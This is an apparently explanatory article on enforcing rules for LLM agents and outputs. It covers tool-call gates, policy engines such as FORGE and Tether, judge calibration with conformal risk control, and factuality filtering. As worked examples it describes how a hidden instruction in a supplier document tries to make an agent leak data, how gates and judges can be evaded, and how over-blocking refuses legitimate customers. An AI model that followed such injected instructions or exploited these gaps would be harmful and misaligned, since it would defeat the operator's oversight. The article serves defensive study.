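If a cell is still empty after 117 rollouts, the operator can be 95 percent confident that random interventions would reach it less than 5 percent of the time. A more skilful intervention might still reach it. If the cell represents something harmful, a rate just under 5 percent is not reassuring. Lowering the threshold $p$ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the number of rollouts required to 5,989.

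To make a claim about many openings, the researchers repeat the procedure for a random sample of openings and keep only the cells that every opening reached. Each repetition can fail, so each one needs a smaller $\delta$. With 20 cells and their usual settings, which aim for 90 percent of openings and 95 percent confidence overall, one workable plan is 64 openings with 211 rollouts each, or about 13,500 conversations.

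This procedure can also leave out cells that belong in the set. A cell that is reachable from 95 percent of openings meets the 90 percent standard, but with a sample of 64 openings the procedure would keep it only about 4 percent of the time. *GenCtrl* mistakenly states that the estimate never leaves out a cell that belongs, but its theorem limits only the cells that the estimate wrongly includes. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot.

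### How controllable are real models?

In the main experiment, a simulated user asks a model for a story with a specific formality score between 0 and 1. A classifier scores the story. The user then tells the model that the story was too formal or too informal, gives both the requested and actual scores, and asks again.

After five turns without examples in the first prompt, Gemma3-4B's estimated controllable set covered barely half the range. Sampling can only show that outputs in the rest of the range are rare, so Amo Alonso and Pavone go too far in concluding that no permitted sequence of interventions can produce them. *GenCtrl* also reports a manual check that prompts for the extremes of the scale could succeed. With five examples in the first prompt, the estimated set covered the whole range.

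Feedback did not always bring the model closer to the request. When asked for a formality of 96.31 percent, Qwen3-4B produced a story that scored 99.72. Three rounds of feedback changed the score only slightly, to 99.64, 99.62 and 99.64, as the model alternated between ways of saying "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." All four scores were within the experiment's tolerance of 10 points. In other conversations, the models overshot the target.

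The table shows how much of the range the estimated controllable set covered after five turns, with five examples in the first prompt.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Text length, 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Even or odd number | Incomplete | 100% | Incomplete |

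No model did well on every task, and success on one task poorly predicted success on another. Larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones, up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Today's leading models are much larger and would probably do better on these tasks, but an operator would have to test them to know.

A model with high coverage can produce a wide range of outputs but may still not produce the one requested. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced pictures across the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. Even Qwen3-14B, when given no examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for choosing a formality at random.

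### What the sampling guarantee assumes

*GenCtrl* describes its bounds as distribution-free, meaning that they hold whatever the distribution of results, so the operator needn't know it in advance. But the operator still has to choose which openings and interventions to sample and how to score the output, and *GenCtrl* states that the guarantee covers only those choices.

If the airline draws its openings from routine booking requests, the result would not cover angry messages during a snowstorm or messages from someone trying to make the assistant misbehave. If the airline replaces its formality classifier, it has to start again.

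### Why separate guarantees don't add up

When an operator controls several properties at once, controllers that each work as designed can undo one another's corrections. Suppose the airline adds a politeness sensor with weights (4, 3) to the negativity sensor with weights (3, 4). Politeness reads 0.5 and must stay above 0.4. The negativity controller applies its correction of (−0.036, −0.048), which lowers negativity from 0.9 to 0.6 but also lowers politeness to 0.212. The politeness controller then brings politeness back to 0.4, which raises negativity to about 0.78, outside its band again.

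A single controller that accounted for both limits could satisfy them with a correction of about (0.071, −0.129). That correction is nearly 2.5 times as long as the one for negativity alone, and larger corrections put fluency at greater risk. For other pairs of rules, there may be no correction that satisfies both.

The same difficulty arises between controllers that act at different speeds. A follow-up message changes the text from which the model computes its activations, and a correction to the activations changes the tokens available to a decoding controller. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that researchers have designed and tested these controllers one at a time, and that nobody has yet coordinated them using the methods other engineering fields have for fast and slow control loops.

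Statistical guarantees also have to be renewed when the system changes. If the airline measures which replies its assistant can produce and then switches on an activation controller, it has to repeat the sampling with the controller running. But a token mask applied last, just before the decoder picks a token, still guarantees the format, because that guarantee never depended on the model's scores.

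## Which rules can a gate enforce on an agent's actions without exception?

Like a token mask, a gate on an agent's actions can guarantee that a rule holds regardless of how the model arrived at its proposal. The airline's requirement B, that the assistant never cancels a booking the fare rules protect, looks like a good candidate. But no gate can enforce every rule, however well engineers build it, and computer scientists worked out much of the reason long before agents existed.

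### Safety and liveness

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far in one run, so Schneider derives three conditions that any rule it enforces must meet. First, whether a run complies must depend on that run alone, which excludes rules that compare several runs. Second, later actions must not be able to undo a breach, because the program might stop before taking them. Third, every breach must be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a point at which to stop the run.

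A rule that meets all three conditions is called a safety property, a technical term that also covers rules that have little to do with danger. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows every action. The first file read moves it permanently to "file read", where it allows every action except sending.

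A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer gets an answer. An answer can still come however long a customer has waited, so no finite run breaks the rule. In Schneider's example, a service provider has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the provider deliver, because the provider may do nothing.

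Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. "Every customer gets an answer within 60 seconds" is broken as soon as 60 seconds pass without an answer. A gate still can't enforce it, because it can block the assistant's actions but can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about limits on how long a system may deny somebody a resource, and adds that a monitor can enforce such a limit if it counts program steps instead of seconds. A gate can therefore enforce a safety property only if it can prevent every step that would break it.

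Safety rules are easier to combine than the politeness and negativity controllers, which undid each other's corrections. Schneider shows that monitors running together enforce all their rules, because each can only rule out more runs, and ruling out runs never breaks a safety rule. The airline can therefore add a refund limit alongside its fare rules without proving either guarantee again. This holds for gates that only block actions. If a gate replaces an action, the replacement has to pass the other gates too.

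### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action and insert it later. Suppose the rule is that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The edit automaton holds each proposed payment until the program proposes its confirmation, then releases both. If the program never proposes the confirmation, the payment is never made. The automaton therefore enforces the rule, even though the rule is not a safety property.

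This requires delaying the payment, which is often difficult with an agent. The assistant may need the payment tool's reply, such as a reference number, before it can write the confirmation. In that case, the payment and the confirmation would each wait for the other.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce when it must decide on each tool call immediately and nobody can undo the call.

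### What a gate can enforce on irreversible actions

In Ray's model, the agent proposes one action at a time, and the gate allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. The decision may depend on the actions carried out so far, the new proposal, and the answers to a fixed set of factual questions, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. The theorem assumes these answers are always correct, so checks that can err need a statistical treatment.

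Ray sets two requirements. A gate is sound if the actions carried out never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or changes anything in a run whose proposals all comply. For any rule $P$ that at least one run satisfies, the theorem is:

$$\text{some gate is sound and transparent for } P \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$$

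Here $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ is the set of finite sequences of actions that have not yet broken the rule. $\Pi$ is the set of factual questions, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of comparisons that the rule language allows, such as whether two names match or a total is below a limit. $\mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ contains the sets of sequences that a register automaton can recognise using those comparisons and the answers to those questions. A register automaton is a machine with a finite number of states, a few stored values and, in Ray's version, counters. In other words, a gate of this kind can enforce exactly the safety rules whose breaches it can recognise from the records it keeps.

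The right-to-left direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly the actions that would take the automaton into a bad state. It is sound because a run can break a safety property only by entering a bad state, and transparent because a compliant run never enters one.

For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks the rule even though each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of a compliant run. If the agent proposes this endless run one action at a time, then at each step the gate has the same information it would have in a compliant run, where transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole run, which contradicts soundness. So the rule must be a safety property. The gate itself is then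 the automaton the theorem requires, because the sequences it lets through unchanged are exactly the compliant ones.

The rule "Every payment is eventually confirmed" fails this test. The endless run is a payment followed by nothing. The agent may never confirm a payment that the gate allows, but if the gate blocks the payment, it may be stopping an agent that would have confirmed it. Ray also shows that it wouldn't help for the gate to substitute actions or decide at random.

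An operator who needs this rule has to change the tools instead of the gate. For example, one tool could take the payment and issue the confirmation in a single transaction, so the agent cannot stop between them. The operator could also settle for a related safety rule, such as "no other action between a payment and its confirmation". That rule keeps the agent from moving on to other work, but the agent can still do nothing, like Schneider's service provider.

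### A spending cap of 500

Ray's running example is an assistant that may send each recipient only up to a fixed amount per day. The gate keeps a running total $s_k$ for each recipient $k$ and compares it with the cap $c$ whenever the agent proposes a transfer of $v$:

$$\text{if } s_k + v \le c, \text{ allow and set } s_k \leftarrow s_k + v; \quad \text{otherwise block}$$

With a cap of 500, four transfers to the same recipient on the same day would go as follows.

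| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | Allow |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | Allow |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | Block |
| 50 | 450 | 500 | Allow |

The third transfer is small, so a gate that doesn't track earlier transfers would let it through. The fourth passes because the blocked transfer has no effect and doesn't count towards the total.

The gate has to store one total for each recipient and day. The date must come from a clock the agent can't set. A new day starts a new total, so nothing has to reset the old one. The gate doesn't need the conversation or the agent's reasons, and no message from a customer or an attacker can change the total.

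The gate should add each amount to the recipient's total as soon as it allows the transfer. If it waited until the bank had confirmed the transfer, it would check two transfers of 50 proposed at the same moment against the same total of 450. Both would pass, and the recipient would get 550. If the bank rejects a transfer after the gate has added it, the total is too high until somebody corrects it, and the gate may block a transfer that it should have allowed.

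### Requirement B

Requirement B is simpler to enforce than a spending cap because a single action, cancelling a protected booking, breaches it. The gate can stop that action using only the booking record and the fare rules at the time of the call, without keeping a running total. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) implements such gates as small Python functions that check a tool's arguments against the database. If the fare rules protect booking K7M2QX, the gate blocks every call to cancel it, even if the customer has persuaded the agent to try.

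Some fare rules depend on facts that the airline doesn't hold. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a policy engine that includes rules for a simulated airline. Under these rules, the right to cancel can depend on the customer's reason, which software extracts from the conversation and might record wrongly. A gate can enforce "cancel only if the recorded reason is on the list" without exception, but not "cancel only if the customer is really ill". So it can enforce requirement B without exception only where the protection follows from the airline's own records.

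A gate on tool calls also doesn't control what the agent writes, a limit that *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into gates, points out in its own system. The airline's assistant could tell a customer that a protected ticket is refundable, and the gate would then block the assistant's attempt to cancel it.

### What the guarantee assumes

Every relevant action has to pass through the gate. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some well hidden, and that a rule about sending must cover them all. The airline might put its gate on the cancellation tool and forget that the refund tool also cancels the booking. The agent must also be unable to change the gate's rules and records, because if it could reset the spending total, it could spend without limit.

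The gate's records must be true and current. Suppose the gate finds that the airline's rules allow a cancellation, and a second later a colleague changes the booking to a protected fare. If the cancellation then goes through, the assistant has broken the rule even though the gate's check was correct at the time. The airline can prevent this by running the check and the cancellation as one database transaction. FORGE deals with a related delay by holding each decision until its records include everything that led to the proposed action.

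The rule must also be written correctly, because a gate enforces only what it is given. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Company policies may be easier to translate than planning problems. In *NOMOS*, compiled rules refused 228 of the 234 airline calls that a reference set of rules refused, and 153 of 190 retail calls. But any clause that the compiler misses is "silently unenforced". The gate still enforces the rules it has, and the trace records a call that the missing clause forbids as allowed.

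Finally, a gate that crashes or takes too long must block the action, which engineers call failing closed. A gate that fails open lets the action through unchecked. This keeps the service running but gives up the guarantee, and an attacker who can overload the gate can choose when that happens. Failing closed also blocks legitimate actions, so customers with refundable tickets can't cancel while the gate is down.

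A similar choice arises when the gate is working but no rule covers the action. Ray's analysable rule language treats missing cases as breaches, while FORGE lets the operator choose the default. If the airline allows uncovered actions by default and gives its assistant a new tool for transferring bookings to other passengers, every transfer will pass until somebody writes a rule for transfers.

### Can software check a rule set in advance?

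An operator wants to find mistakes in a rule set before using it. One basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything. Suppose a rule forbids messaging a customer who has withdrawn consent, but the engineer forgot to make the withdrawal change the gate's state. The rule can then never block a message, and software that detected this would be useful.

Ray proves that no software can tell, for every rule set, whether a breach is possible if the rule language is rich enough. A language with two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero is rich enough, because two such counters can imitate any computer program. Ray constructs rules that follow a program step by step and reach a breach exactly when the program finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a breach was possible could therefore always tell whether a program would finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible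 in the 1930s. The gate itself avoids this problem because it only has to process one action at a time.

The check becomes possible for a more limited language in which counters only go up, rules compare counters only with fixed numbers, and each recipient has separate records. Once a total passes the cap, its exact size no longer matters, so with a cap of 500 and whole-number amounts, the software needs to distinguish only 502 values: 0 to 500, and anything higher. Recipients don't affect one another, so if any recipient's total can break the rule, a run with a single recipient can show it. The memory the analysis needs therefore grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the analysis may still take a very long time.

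Many practical rules fit this language, including daily caps, rate limits, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending anything after a user revokes permission. The rule "Refunds to a customer never exceed that customer's payments" doesn't fit, because it compares two running totals. A gate can still enforce it by storing both totals. The airline would lose only the assurance that software can always analyse the rules in advance, and a tool may still be able to analyse a particular rule set.

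### What FORGE and Tether prove and what they trust

FORGE and Tether are two recent policy engines that differ in how much of the guarantee a computer has checked. FORGE records an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results as a graph, with links showing which events may have influenced others. Operators write rules in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from stored facts. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if it may depend on both an untrusted document and a secret file. For example, a supplier's document might contain a hidden instruction to send out company data. If an agent reads it, then opens a secret file and tries to email an outsider, the graph links the email to both sources and FORGE blocks it without having to detect the hidden instruction.

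FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules deny it. Palumbo and colleagues derive this from the design, assuming that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and supplies the rules with accurate facts. The operator therefore has to trust the code that intercepts actions, the code that records the links, and the monitor that applies the rules. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful actions that the rules permit. Evaluating the rules for one action always finishes, and in customer-service tests it typically took less than a millisecond. Analysing a whole rule set in advance is harder, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can be incomplete when rules refer to themselves.

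*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) controls agents that type commands into a computer. A command may run a script whose effects nobody can predict from the command's text. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It translates what it observes into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", then keeps or discards the changes according to the rules. This recovers a little of the edit automaton's power, because Tether can hold back effects while it checks the rules.

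Tether also labels files by sensitivity. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command. Although the two commands are identical, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report file received the inventory's label when it was overwritten.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that adding a permissive rule can never override an existing denial. For the 24 rules in their test policy, they proved seven further properties, including that data marked secret never reaches the agent. These proofs cover runs of any length. Tether's proofs and Ray's spending cap show that gates can guarantee more than single steps or short horizons. Dantas and colleagues, whose main search ended in May 2026, found that runtime guarantees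 covered only those, which may be true of the systems they surveyed.

The proofs concern abstract actions, so they apply to real commands only if Tether translates those commands correctly. The operator has to trust this translation, along with the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy and Lean itself. When Sistla and colleagues had an agent attack early versions, they found gaps in the translation, such as its handling of hard links, which give one file several names. Over three versions, the share of successful attacks fell from 40 percent to zero. The Lean proofs could not have revealed these gaps, and ten test tasks are too few to show that none remain.

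In recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in which it could trace and model every step. Many of the other runs involved background processes or databases, which Tether could only block entirely. In others, the attack was in the content, such as malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor could handle these. They refined their policy using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether could do worse on new tasks.

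Two settings in the evaluation would need attention in a deployment. The test policy allows any action that no rule mentions, and the scoring counted a time-out as letting the run through. No attack succeeded through a time-out in these tests, but an operator who wants a guarantee would have to make time-outs block the action.

### Rules that block too much

A gate that blocks every action satisfies any safety rule. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and that in the extreme case the stricter rule permits no runs. The airline could meet requirement B by never letting the assistant cancel anything.

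Ray's transparency requirement rules out such a gate, but only for the rule as written. If an engineer writes "non-refundable fares are protected" as "discounted fares are protected", a gate can be sound and transparent for the written rule and still refuse every customer with a refundable discount ticket.

Engineers sometimes deliberately enforce a stricter rule than the one they want. Whether a program has leaked a secret depends partly on what it would have done had the secret been different, which a monitor can't detect by watching one run. Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead. Tether, for example, treats data as having moved between two files whenever a program reads one and then writes the other. It stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, 17 of those 74 because a command such as a search of the whole disk had opened secret files. Most of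 the other false alarms came from agents editing protected files without being asked to, which an operator might well want to stop.

A gate that blocks every cancellation allows no violations, so the airline could not tell from a count of violations that a rule is too strict. It would have to review a sample of the blocked calls to find customers who were entitled to cancel.

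## What can be promised when the check is itself a fallible judgement?

A gate can enforce the fare rules exactly, because the airline's records show whether a booking is protected, but no record shows whether a message breaks a rule against disclosing somebody's personal data. "The passenger in 14C has just had surgery" reveals something private without giving a name, while "Your passport number ends in 42" is harmless if the reader owns the passport. To enforce a rule like this, the airline needs a judge, a model or classifier that estimates whether a message breaks the rule and is sometimes wrong.

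The judges that Ray tested read a proposed action and give it a risk score from 0 to 100. The gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violations that the gate lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but usually blocks more acceptable actions.

### The best attainable trade-off

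Suppose the airline's judge rates each outgoing message as low, medium or high risk. It rates 70 percent of violations high, 25 percent medium and 5 percent low. It rates 5 percent of acceptable messages high, 25 percent medium and 70 percent low. The airline then has these options.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Block high | 30% | 5% |
| Block high and a random half of medium | 17.5% | 17.5% |
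| Block high and medium | 5% | 30% |
| Block everything | 0% | 100% |

A rule that uses only the rating can decide only how often to block each of the three ratings. The most efficient order depends on the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{violation})}{P(s \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

Here $s$ is the rating. The ratio is 14 for high, 1 for medium and about 0.07 for low, so blocking high-rated messages first stops the most violations for each acceptable message blocked. A gate that blocked medium but allowed high would miss 75 percent of violations and block 25 percent of acceptable messages. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that blocking from the highest ratio down, with a random choice at the boundary if needed, gives the lowest false-block rate for any chosen miss rate.

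These best pairs of rates form a curve. Ray points out that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can get below it. A wrapper could rescale the rating or pass it to another program, but a violation rated medium would still look the same as an acceptable message rated medium. A simple threshold reaches the curve only if a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio.

Missing fewer harmful tasks can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Ray calibrated GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on a benchmark of 176 harmful and 176 harmless agent tasks. At a setting that missed about 5 percent of the harmful tasks, the model blocked 44 percent of the harmless ones. It blocked 16 percent of them when misses rose to 15 percent, and 5 percent when misses rose to 25 percent.

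A second judge's score adds information, so the pair has its own trade-off curve between missed violations and wrongly blocked messages. The airline still has to combine the two scores well. Suppose each judge misses 10 percent of violations and wrongly blocks 10 percent of acceptable messages, and the gate blocks whenever either judge flags a message. The combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent and the false-block rate from 10 to 20 percent, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap.

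No judge can use facts it doesn't receive, however many judges read a message. Ray shows this with 123 pairs of tool calls. Within each pair, the call and the instruction behind it were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output, which had no authority to give it. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance at telling them apart. When the judges also received the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and scored both versions the same in the rest, while a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored them the same in every pair. Extra information therefore helps only a judge that can use it. For personal data, the deciding fact is often who will receive the message, so the airline should include the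 recipient in what the judge reads.

### How misses add up

An agent may act many times in one run. If it attempts ten violations and the judge has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through the gate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Most runs contain far fewer violations. If each step is a violation with probability $q$, the judge's miss rate is $\beta$ and the run has $H$ steps, the chance of at least one miss is:

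$$1 - (1 - q\beta)^H$$

With $q$ at 2 percent, $\beta$ at 5 percent and ten steps, this comes to about 1 percent. The operator has to know $q$ to use this figure, and an agent that has started to follow a bad instruction may attempt one violation after another.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent. A judge that fails to flag one seat number as identifying information will probably miss the next one too. For ten violations with a 5 percent miss rate each, the chance of at least one miss ranges from 5 percent, if the misses always occur together, to 50 percent, the sum of the ten rates, if no two ever coincide. An operator can therefore keep the risk for a ten-step run at or below 5 percent, without assuming independence, by holding the miss rate at each step to 0.5 percent.

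### Choosing the threshold from labelled violations

The airline doesn't know its judge's true miss rate at any threshold, only how the judge did on past examples. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for turning those examples into a guarantee.

First, the airline collects violations that people have labelled, say 39 of them, and has the judge score each one. It then chooses a target miss rate $\alpha$, say 10 percent. For any threshold, let $k$ be the number of the $n$ labelled violations that the gate would miss. The airline uses the highest threshold for which:

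$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 39 violations, $k + 1$ can be at most 4, so the gate is allowed to miss up to three of them. If no two scores are equal, the threshold is the fourth-lowest score. The miss rate on the labelled violations is 3 out of 39, or 7.7 percent, which is below the target because of the finite-sample correction. The correction adds 1 to both the 3 and the 39, which treats the next violation, one the airline hasn't seen yet, as if the gate had already missed it.

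This works because, if nothing sets the next violation apart from the 39, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places when all 40 are sorted by score. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the lowest four places, and the chance of that is 4 in 40, exactly the 10 percent target.

The argument does not depend on how the judge works or how its scores are distributed. The guarantee is therefore the same for a poor judge as for a good one, but a poor judge blocks more acceptable messages to meet it. Conformal risk control does not guarantee anything about false blocks, so the airline has to measure those separately on acceptable messages.

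### What the promise averages over

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the labelled examples and the next case. It therefore describes the average result across many operators who each collected their own examples, whereas the airline calibrates once and must use the threshold it gets.

If many airlines each calibrate on 19 independent violations and set the threshold at the lowest score, their true miss rates will average 5 percent. But any one airline has a 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 percent, chance of a true miss rate above 5 percent, and about a 14 percent chance of one above 10 percent. To be 95 percent confident that its own miss rate is below 5 percent, an airline needs 59 violations with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

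The promise also averages over kinds of violation. If 90 percent of disclosures are phone numbers, which the judge always catches, and 10 percent are medical details, which it misses half the time, the overall miss rate is 5 percent. The airline meets its target even though half of the medical disclosures go out. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this problem for tool calls by setting a separate threshold and error target for each kind of field, based on the field's role in the call. Each kind then needs enough labelled violations of its own, and the method pools the kinds that have too few.

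### The smallest useful sample

The most favourable case is a threshold that catches every labelled violation. Setting $k$ to zero gives:

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

A 5 percent target therefore needs at least 19 violations, and the 0.5 percent per-step target for a ten-step run needs at least 199. With fewer, no threshold satisfies the condition, so the method maintains the guarantee by blocking every message the assistant tries to send.

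A careful airline may not have 199 real disclosures of personal data. It could make some up, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

Ray also describes a less demanding method, which treats a whole run as one example and counts it as a failure if any violation gets through. The target then applies directly to runs, and 19 labelled runs can be enough however many steps they have. But if only 1 percent of conversations contain a violation, an assistant with no gate already keeps failures below 5 percent of conversations. To learn how well the gate handles violations, the airline would have to calibrate on conversations that contain them.

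### A test of 23 judges

Ray tried the method on 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and classifiers built as safety filters. Each scored the same 132 items from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks. The other 35, which counted as violations, were goals an attacker might try to make an agent carry out. The judges received only the text of each instruction, not the conversation or a tool call.

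Ray split the items in half at random 500 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and testing it on the other, then swapping the halves. With a target of 5 percent, every judge had to block everything because the sample was too small. A 5 percent target needs 19 violations to set a threshold, and half of the 35 available is only 17 or 18, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. Using all 35 would have been enough to set a threshold but would have left none for testing it.

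At a target of 10 percent, 17 violations are enough. The reference judge, Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, then missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of the acceptable tasks (uncertainty range 66 to 90 percent). If the same rate applied to an airline assistant that sends 10,000 acceptable messages a day, the gate would stop 7,800 of them. Having staff review the blocked messages would help little, because they would have to read most of the assistant's output.

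Because each half contained so few violations, the correction required a threshold that missed none of them. The lowest-scoring violation therefore determined how much the gate blocked, and a single violation that looks harmless can push the threshold far down. Relaxing the target to 20 percent raised Gemma's observed miss rate to 13.8 percent, but its uncertainty range extended to 26.4 percent, so the test could not confirm that Gemma met the target.

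Ray tested four target miss rates for each judge, 92 combinations in all. The gate blocked everything in 24 of them. In another 26, even the upper end of the miss rate's uncertainty range met the target. In the remaining 42, the observed miss rate met the target but the upper end of its range did not.

A common measure of a judge is the chance that it scores a random violation above a random acceptable item. For the 23 judges, this chance ranged from 66 to 86 percent, and larger models were not consistently better. The task was also difficult, since some attack goals read like ordinary requests and counted as violations only because of their source, which the judges had no way of knowing. Giving the judges better information might therefore improve the results as much as using a better model.

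### Removing claims until an answer is reliable

The same kind of calibration can control an answer's content. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) splits an answer into separate claims and removes those with low confidence scores. In one of its examples, removing the false claim that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho leaves the true claim that he was the 16th US president. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning, where a claim may make no sense if an earlier step is removed.

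To calibrate the method, people or a model label the claims in a set of answers as true or false. For each answer, software finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. It then chooses one threshold for future use, high enough to remove every false claim from at least the target share of the labelled answers after the finite-sample correction. A 95 percent target means that 95 percent of answers should contain no false claim, not that 95 percent of the claims in each answer should be true.

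Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on questions for which a model looks up documents in up to three rounds. They used two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, and 60 questions from each of three public datasets. They calibrated on half of each set of 60 and tested on the other half, averaging the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the range across the six combinations of model and dataset.

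| | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with any claims left | 100% | 32–78% | 10–51% |

The filter came close to the 90 percent target and met the 95 percent one, but largely by deleting answers. An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 96 percent of answers counted as successes at the 95 percent target, but about 90 percent of all answers were empty. Only 72 percent of the remaining answers were free of unsupported claims. Customers who got a reply would therefore see a much higher error rate than the 5 percent the target suggests.

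The small sample made this worse. With 30 calibration questions and a 95 percent target, the correction allows no failures, so the most difficult answer sets the threshold for all the others. Rehman and Yeh also had each model check its own claims against the documents and a reference answer. If a model failed to recognise its own mistakes, both the calibration and the reported results would be too favourable.

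A stricter target did not guarantee that the remaining claims were more accurate. With GPT-4o mini on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the share of remaining claims with support fell from 90.7 to 85.5 percent when the target rose from 90 to 95 percent. Raising a threshold can never add a false claim, but it can remove a larger proportion of the true claims than of the false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly for measures that can worsen as the threshold rises, so an operator can't simply substitute the share of true claims for the original measure.

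Better scores would reduce the loss of true claims. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by their similarity to the documents, but a false claim can closely resemble a true sentence. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared scores from language models with those from small classifiers trained to tell whether a text supports a statement. One 184-million-parameter classifier did about as well as a much larger language model with less than a hundredth of the computation. At strict targets, however, filtering by any of the scores still removed most true claims.

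### Declining to answer

A controller can withhold the whole answer, rather than delete individual claims, when the judge's confidence is low. The operator can then set the target only for the answers that customers receive, so that withheld answers don't count as successes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) works out how many answers any such method must withhold.

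Let $\mu$ be the model's average error rate, $\alpha$ the target and $p$ the share of answers that the controller releases. The released answers can contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the average error. The withheld ones can contribute at most $1-p$, which happens if they are all wrong. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, and therefore:

$$1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

A model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24 percent when it picked out names in news text. To bring the average error down to 10 percent in the answers it releases, a controller has to withhold at least 15.6 percent of all answers. It can withhold that few only if they are all completely wrong, which would take a nearly perfect judge. On the short-answer version of Natural Questions, where the smaller models had an average error of 80 percent, a controller would have to withhold at least 78 percent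 to reach the same target.

An operator can do this calculation before building anything. If the model is wrong far more often than the target allows, a better threshold won't be enough and the operator needs a better model. The leading models of late 2026 make fewer errors on such tasks than the ones Kotte tested, so they would have to withhold less. The tested models' own confidence was a poor guide to their error rates. It averaged between 74 and 97 percent, while the error rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent. At strict targets, the best of Kotte's three calibration methods could certify a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target.

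### What breaks the promise

All these guarantees rest on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. That assumption made the next violation equally likely to take any of the 40 places. If new violations tend to look more harmless than the old ones, they will take the lowest places more often and the miss rate will exceed the target.

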